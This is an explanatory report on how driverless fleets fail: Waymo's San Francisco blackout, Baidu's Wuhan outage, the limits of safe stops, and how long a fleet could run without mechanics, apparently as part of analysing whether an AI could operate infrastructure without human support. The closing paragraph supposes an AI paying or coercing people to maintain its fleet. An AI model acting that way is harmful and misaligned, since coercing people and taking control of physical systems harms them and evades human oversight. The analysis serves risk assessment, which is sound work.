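Waymo's remote agents fell behind on requests during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and 829 of them drove in the affected area that day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a large fleet. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

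- **Noon:** The first signals go dark. For several hours Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble.
- **2:18 p.m.:** Firefighters set out for the substation. They find a Waymo car blocking traffic there and have to move it to make room for more crews.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual volume, and some cars wait at dark junctions for an answer.
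- **5:14 p.m.:** An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.:** Firefighters go to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units. A dispatcher who phones Waymo about it is still on hold at 5:53.
- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends its service and speeds up its effort to park the cars or bring them back.
- **6 to 8 p.m.:** The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day.

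The queue grew because many cars needed brief help at once. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes, even with 70 agents, Waymo's worldwide total two months later, working only on San Francisco. In six minutes, traffic can fill a junction and cause more stops. Stanford CIS points out that some stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

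The phone line for emergency services had the same problem. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mobile networks also failed in the blackout, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though in its filing Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

The scale of the disruption is less certain than the timeline. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency, but concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says at least 63 of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo recorded ended with someone retrieving the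 car by hand. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way. SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

Waymo made several changes afterwards:

- An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there know why the signals are dark and send fewer requests.
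- Hotline staff get more training, and a triage system ranks problems by urgency.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised but declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. The new software should help in the next blackout, because the cars had already crossed most of the dark junctions successfully, but it deals with only one kind of emergency. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

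### The Wuhan stall

Waymo's cars kept their software and most of their connections in the blackout, but Baidu's Apollo Go fleet in Wuhan apparently lost its connection to the company's servers. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the robotaxis began to stop on the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Police said 100 or more stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had over 1,000 vehicles in the city, so most of the fleet either wasn't on the road or kept working.

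One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when the car stopped. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and about half an hour passed before an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also reports that other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, though nobody was hurt.

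Police blamed a "system failure", and Baidu had not publicly explained the cause by late April. The cars most likely lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop in place, as 数智研究社 (2026), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, suggests. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, gave Wang a similar explanation, reasoning that so many cars were unlikely to have separate driving faults at once.

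The fault lasted one evening but interrupted service for months. China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide in April, and Baidu's Wuhan service stayed shut while officials investigated (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026)). Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, then began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Early press reports said Apollo Go would resume in Wuhan within days, but on 9 July most of its cars there were still under covers in remote car parks.

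### Why a safe stop halts the service

A minimal risk condition is the right response to a fault in one vehicle. If a car can't tell whether a junction is safe, waiting protects its passengers and everyone nearby, and only one trip is delayed. But when a hundred cars stop at once, they block the roads that ambulances and recovery crews need. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that the designers of Apollo Go's "safe stop" had not allowed for many cars stopping together.

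Zhu argued that Apollo Go's cars should have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic lanes. A draft national standard in China, finished in June, would require vehicles to cope with a lost connection or failed remote assistance using only their onboard systems. Pulling over would protect people much better, but it would still strand the passengers, or the cargo if these were trucks, so a fleet could keep delivering only if its vehicles could safely continue driving.

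Cautious vehicles are also easy to stop on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet was enough to immobilise a robotaxi, which has no driver to get out and remove it. Violence is a more serious threat. A photograph published with Gioino (2026) shows a Waymo car burning during protests in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025. The same day, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response, and the mayor eventually had to text the company. Blocking a few roads or depots could stop a large fleet much faster than burning vehicles one at a time.

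### A thousand cars without mechanics

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis keep their power, network, remote helpers and charging staff, but nobody repairs them. In February 2026 Waymo's cars averaged about 1,333 miles a week. There seem to be no public figures for robotaxi tyre life or breakdown rates, so the other inputs are assumptions based partly on ordinary cars.

- **Tyres** last 30,000 miles, and the cars start with tyres at every stage of wear. Some therefore wear out in the first week, and the last after about 22 weeks.
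- **Faults** put a car out of service once every 20,000 miles on average. This includes punctures, broken sensors and damage from collisions. At Waymo's latest rate in California, the fleet would have about eight collisions in the first week, though many would be minor.
- **Stranding** happens when a car stops somewhere and needs a person to fetch it. If that is the outcome of 2% of assisted stops, a car gets stranded about 0.13 times a week. Without a recovery crew, it stays there.

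| Week | Cars left, tyre wear only | Tyre wear and faults | Tyre wear, faults and stranding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 960 | 890 | 780 |
| 2 | 910 | 800 | 610 |
| 3 | 870 | 710 | 480 |
| 4 | 820 | 630 | 370 |
| 5 | 780 | 560 | 290 |
| 6 | 730 | 490 | 230 |
| 7 | 690 | 430 | 170 |
| 8 | 640 | 380 | 130 |
| 12 | 470 | 210 | 40 |
| 16 | 290 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 110 | 30 | Almost none |

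If recovery crews kept working but repairs stopped, half the fleet would be out of service in just under six weeks. If recovery stopped too, it would take less than three. Doubling tyre life and halving the number of faults would extend the six weeks to about twelve, but no plausible assumptions would keep the fleet running for years.

Stranding is the largest loss in the first weeks and the one that software could reduce most. The estimate may be too high, because the 2% is a guess and a car stuck behind an obstacle might get free when the obstacle moves. It may also be too low, because the table does not count the traffic that stranded cars would block. Tyres could last somewhat longer if the operator accepted bald ones, which still roll but grip badly in the rain.

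Trucks would probably wear out sooner than robotaxis. Aurora's busiest trucks drive more than 4,000 miles a week, three times as far as a robotaxi. If they averaged one fault every 20,000 miles, half of them would be out of service in about three and a half weeks. Truck tyres last much longer than car tyres, but a truck also needs oil, filters and brake parts.

### Support work that machines could take over

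Remote assistance is the easiest support job to automate. Companies already train their software on the answers people give, and Motional told Markey that it does this to reduce the need for help. A bigger AI model in a data centre could also answer some of the questions that the car's own computer can't. It could help a thousand cars at once, which would have been useful in the blackout, but it would need a working connection. None of the seven companies told Markey that it uses AI in place of its remote staff. In the Austin school bus case, a human agent gave the wrong answer, which is a reason to expect that an AI could eventually match the staff on accuracy, though it doesn't show that one already can.

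Machines at the Yimin mine swap truck batteries with over 98% success, and Hong Kong's airport has automated charging for its tractors. When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, it showed wireless charging and a robotic arm that cleaned the cabin, but these demonstrations are weaker evidence than the mine's daily use. Freight vehicles need much less cleaning because they carry no passengers, though someone or something still has to clean their sensors.

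Repair is much further from being automated. Start-ups have tested robots that change tyres, and a driverless car could drive itself to one unless it had a dead motor or a bent wheel. A mechanic may also have to work out what is wrong before replacing anything. In their letters, the seven companies give no example of a robot doing this kind of repair. Waymo's letter to Markey mentions new jobs for mechanics, whom the company would have little reason to pay if machines could already do the work.

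Parts and roads depend on people far from the depot. A lidar sensor comes from a factory with its own suppliers, and much of the natural rubber in tyres comes from trees that people tap by hand. Road crews clear drains and fallen trees. Fewer roadworks would help Waymo's cars for a while, because they have had trouble in construction zones, but uncleared damage from the first bad storm would probably outweigh that benefit.

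The best argument that a fleet could survive is that it may not need to be large. An operator with 1,000 cars could run 100 and keep 900 in reserve, replacing each car as it fails. Under the assumptions in the wear-out example, the operator could keep 100 cars running at full mileage for about 72 weeks with recovery crews, or about 39 weeks without them. Parked cars would deteriorate a little, and someone or something would have to keep their batteries charged. But 39 weeks is long enough to matter if the cars are carrying replacement parts for a power station and the operator can use the time to restore other services.

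A few mechanics would keep a driverless fleet running much longer. If one technician can look after 25 cars, a fleet of 100 needs four. The fleet would use about 900 tyres a year, which would take about 230 hours to fit at 15 minutes each, and a single warehouse could hold several years' supply. An AI that could pay or coerce people would find it far easier to recruit four technicians than drivers for 100 cars, but it would still need a stock of sensors and motors, and roads that other people maintain.
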